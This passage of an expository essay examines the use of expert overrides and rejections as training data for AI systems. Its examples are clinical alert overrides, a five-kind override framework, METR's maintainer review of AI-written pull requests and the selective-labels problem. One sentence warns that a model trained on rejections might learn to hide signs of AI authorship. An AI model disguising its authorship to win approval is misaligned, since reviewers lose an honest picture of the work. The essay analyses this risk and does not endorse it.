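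Sometimes the alert is wrong and the override is a useful correction. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists found the content of 112 out of 647 alerts inappropriate. For example, some warned about potassium in products that contain very little of it.

Physicians' responses also depend on how the software presents an alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. More serious problems tended to get stronger alerts, which explains part of the difference. But physicians who ignore 99 reminders out of 100 have probably not considered each one on its merits. The number of alerts may matter too. In the kidney study,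 the 40 prescribers with more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. This is consistent with *alert fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to frequent warnings, although the two groups may also have had different patients.

Physicians' stated reasons also need careful interpretation. One of the most common was "will monitor", which means the physician accepts that the risk is real and promises to watch for it. Training on that override as a rejection would teach the system that the warning was wrong. Poly and colleagues recommend starting with the kinds of alert that physicians usually override for good reason, such as those about duplicate drugs, and making the rest clearer. A developer could have pharmacists audit a sample of overrides for each type of alert and leave out the types where most overrides were bad.

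### Separating disagreement from lack of practice

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train on overrides according to their causes. It distinguishes five kinds of override, each of which should update a different part of the system. Singh, Gupta and colleagues work for a company, Altitude, and developed the approach while using clinical AI with patients who have long-term illnesses.

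| Kind | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has admitted to not taking a medicine, which is not in the record | The information the system has about patients |
| Judgement | An experienced physician rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing; leave the override out of training |
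| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The information the system has about the clinic |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this treatment and refers the patient elsewhere | A separate model of each clinician's skills |

Ordinary preference training would treat every override as a judgement override, even though there are other kinds. Clinicians don't label their overrides by kind, so the system would have to infer the kind from patterns in their decisions.

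The least obvious kind of override is the capability kind, in which experts reject good advice because they lack the skill to act on it. In a hypothetical example, a system correctly recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure. Of 50 primary-care physicians, 35 override the advice and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they lack practice in starting the treatment. If the system treated each override as evidence that the drug was a poor choice, it would stop recommending it, even though the physicians needed help prescribing it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*.

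Their remedy gives each clinician a capability score κ, from 0 to 1, for each area of medicine. The score enters an extended Bradley-Terry formula:

P(clinician prefers *a* to *r*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)))), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

Here *r* is the recommendation, *a* is what the clinician did instead, and *R* is the value of each. β measures how reliable the person's choices are, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula. Training also multiplies each decision's contribution by β, so a decision's initial effect on the reward model is proportional to β².

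Whether this keeps the system recommending the drug depends on the constants. The system prefers the drug only when 15β²(accept) is greater than 35β²(refer), so the 15 physicians who accept the advice need a β at least 1.53 times that of the 35 who refer. Suppose the capability scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and β₁ is 1. With β₀ = 0.5, the two values of β are 1.4 and 0.7, and the system keeps recommending the drug. With β₀ = 2, they are 2.9 and 2.2, and it still learns to prefer the referral. Singh and colleagues write that their framework resists suppression bias "by construction", but that is true only if the constants are suitable.

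The system also judges how capable each clinician is by checking how well the current reward model predicts their decisions. If that model has learned to prefer referrals, it will predict the 35 physicians' decisions better, and the system will rate them as more capable. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose testing the finished reward model against patients' outcomes, then starting again if the actions it favours are associated with worse results. This test needs statistical methods that separate a treatment's effect from differences between patients.

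Physicians may also override a recommendation because of money or liability. Where insurers pay for each visit, referring the patient brings in more income and may protect the physician from blame. Singh and colleagues would therefore include how the clinic is paid in the reward model's input. This could keep the system from treating a financial motive as a medical one, but the system might also learn to recommend whatever is profitable under that contract. Singh and colleagues prefer to collect overrides where payment depends on patients' health.

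The paper offers a framework without validation results, which it says will follow separately. The distinction between the five kinds is still useful because a developer can ask about it before training anything. But there is no evidence yet that a system can use a log to tell the kinds apart. The company also has a commercial interest in the value of such data.

### Maintainers and automated tests

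Software projects let researchers compare an expert's verdict with an automatic one. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code. *Maintainers*, the people responsible for the project, decide whether to merge it, and automated tests check whether the new code works.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them (METR, 2026). The pull requests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and 265 had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. About half of the pull requests that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

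METR estimated that noise by including 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. These reviews were somewhat artificial, because the problems were old and the maintainers didn't have their usual checking tools. Still, if experts reject about a third of the work that their own projects once accepted, many rejections in a log could depend more on the reviewer or the occasion than on the work.

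The maintainers also reviewed failed attempts at 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one. Failing the tests therefore nearly always meant that an expert would reject the code, while passing was weak evidence that an expert would accept it. This supports the approach of Xu and colleagues, who penalised programs for failing tests but did not reward them for passing.

The maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests mainly because it didn't solve the problem, broke something else, or was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR's *Research Update* (2025) was a smaller comparison in which METR's staff reviewed 15 pull requests from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that each would take a person about 26 minutes to fix. AI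 systems could learn about such faults from expert rejections but not from test results. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier and had only one attempt, without feedback, so newer models may well produce fewer of these faults.

### Why maintainers close pull requests

METR asked its reviewers for reasons, but project logs often contain none. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected pull requests by AI agents. Of these, 35.7% had a clear technical fault, 31.2% ended for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Clear faults accounted for 47.8% of rejections for OpenAI Codex but 24.2% for Devin, so their overall rejection rates would be a poor guide to which agent wrote worse code.

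In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which were still available. No person had seriously reviewed 228 of them, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated checks. Only 67, or 12% of those available, were incorrect, incomplete or unwanted, or ignored a reviewer's instructions. On these figures, about one rejection in eight contained an expert judgement of the work beyond what automated checks had already found.

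Other studies found similar gaps. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers gave no explanation for 38.8% of rejections, and a further 12.3% of the requests closed automatically after inactivity. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found pull requests that people had opened only to try out a coding agent and never meant to merge. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers closed some requests because of the author's profile, because they opposed AI-written code on principle, or because the code "looks AI to me". A model trained on those rejections might learn to hide signs of AI authorship rather than to write better code.

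Acceptances can mislead too. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues examined, 15.4% needed a reviewer's help, and in half of those the reviewer changed the code directly. Rewarding the agent for the merge would give it credit for the reviewer's work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes meant to make programs faster. Nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Most of the tests that came with the changes also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the changes worked.

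Peralta and colleagues recommend using comments, test results and later edits alongside the final decision, and treating unexplained rejections as unknown. *Merged, Not Measured* recommends giving maintainers a measurement they can repeat before they decide. A developer could follow both recommendations with existing tools, but would have to exclude much of the log.

### Outcomes for work that nobody let through

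Even a careful record of decisions doesn't show whether the rejections were right. The hospital can find out how a signed contract turns out, but not what would have happened under one its lawyer rejected. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision being studied determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Without outcomes for rejected contracts, a model can learn that riskier terms are safer. Suppose the lawyer reviews 100 contracts with low liability caps and approves 20, all from suppliers that will hold hardly any patient data. One of the 20 (5%) leads to a serious loss. The lawyer also reviews 100 contracts with high caps and approves 90, of which nine (10%) lead to a serious loss. If the records don't show how much data each supplier holds, a model trained on these outcomes would predict that low caps are safer. The 80 low-cap contracts that the lawyer rejected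 could show otherwise, but they have no outcomes because they never went ahead.

Each kind of record leaves out some of what would have happened if the expert had decided differently. Only published papers can collect citations as journal articles, so citation counts can't show which papers the journals were wrong to reject. When a physician overrides an alert, researchers can see how the patient did, but not how the same patient would have done if the physician had followed it. Software is easier to study because researchers can run rejected code and measure what it does, if the project keeps a copy. They still can't observe how much trouble the code would have caused after years of use.

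Training on the decisions can make the problem worse. Singh and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose clinicians refer too few patients to cardiologists. When the clinicians override referral recommendations, the system learns to make fewer of them, so clinicians have fewer chances to accept one. Some patients who need a cardiologist get worse, but nothing in their records connects this to the missing recommendation. The override rate falls, so the system appears to be improving.

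Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally presenting recommendations that the system now considers unlikely, using test cases with known answers. They would also compare its advice with medical guidelines and track what it has stopped recommending. The hospital could do something similar by sending a random sample of rejected drafts to a second lawyer. This would show which rejections depended on one person, though not how the contracts would have turned out. If drafts are assigned to lawyers at random, the hospital can also compare strict and lenient lawyers. When one lawyer approves 60% of drafts and another approves 80%, the second lawyer's contracts show how some drafts that the first would have rejected turned out.

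Approvals need the same checking, because a lack of objection doesn't always mean agreement. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. A system that counted those acceptances as agreement would become more confident in whatever it already recommended. A lawyer may likewise leave a clause unedited because it is acceptable or because they ran out of time. Recording which clauses the lawyer opened would help, as would occasionally planting a known fault in a test draft to see whether the lawyer catches it.

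The hospital could also ask the lawyer to pick a cause for each rejection from a list adapted from the five kinds of override: missing information, a fault in the draft, lack of time, hospital policy, or a subject outside the lawyer's experience. This would take one click and keep many misleading rejections out of the training data. The answers would not be fully reliable, since few professionals like to admit inexperience, and a lawyer worried about blame may reject a draft to be safe but report a fault in it. A second lawyer who reviewed some of the same drafts without seeing the first lawyer's answers could help identify these cases.
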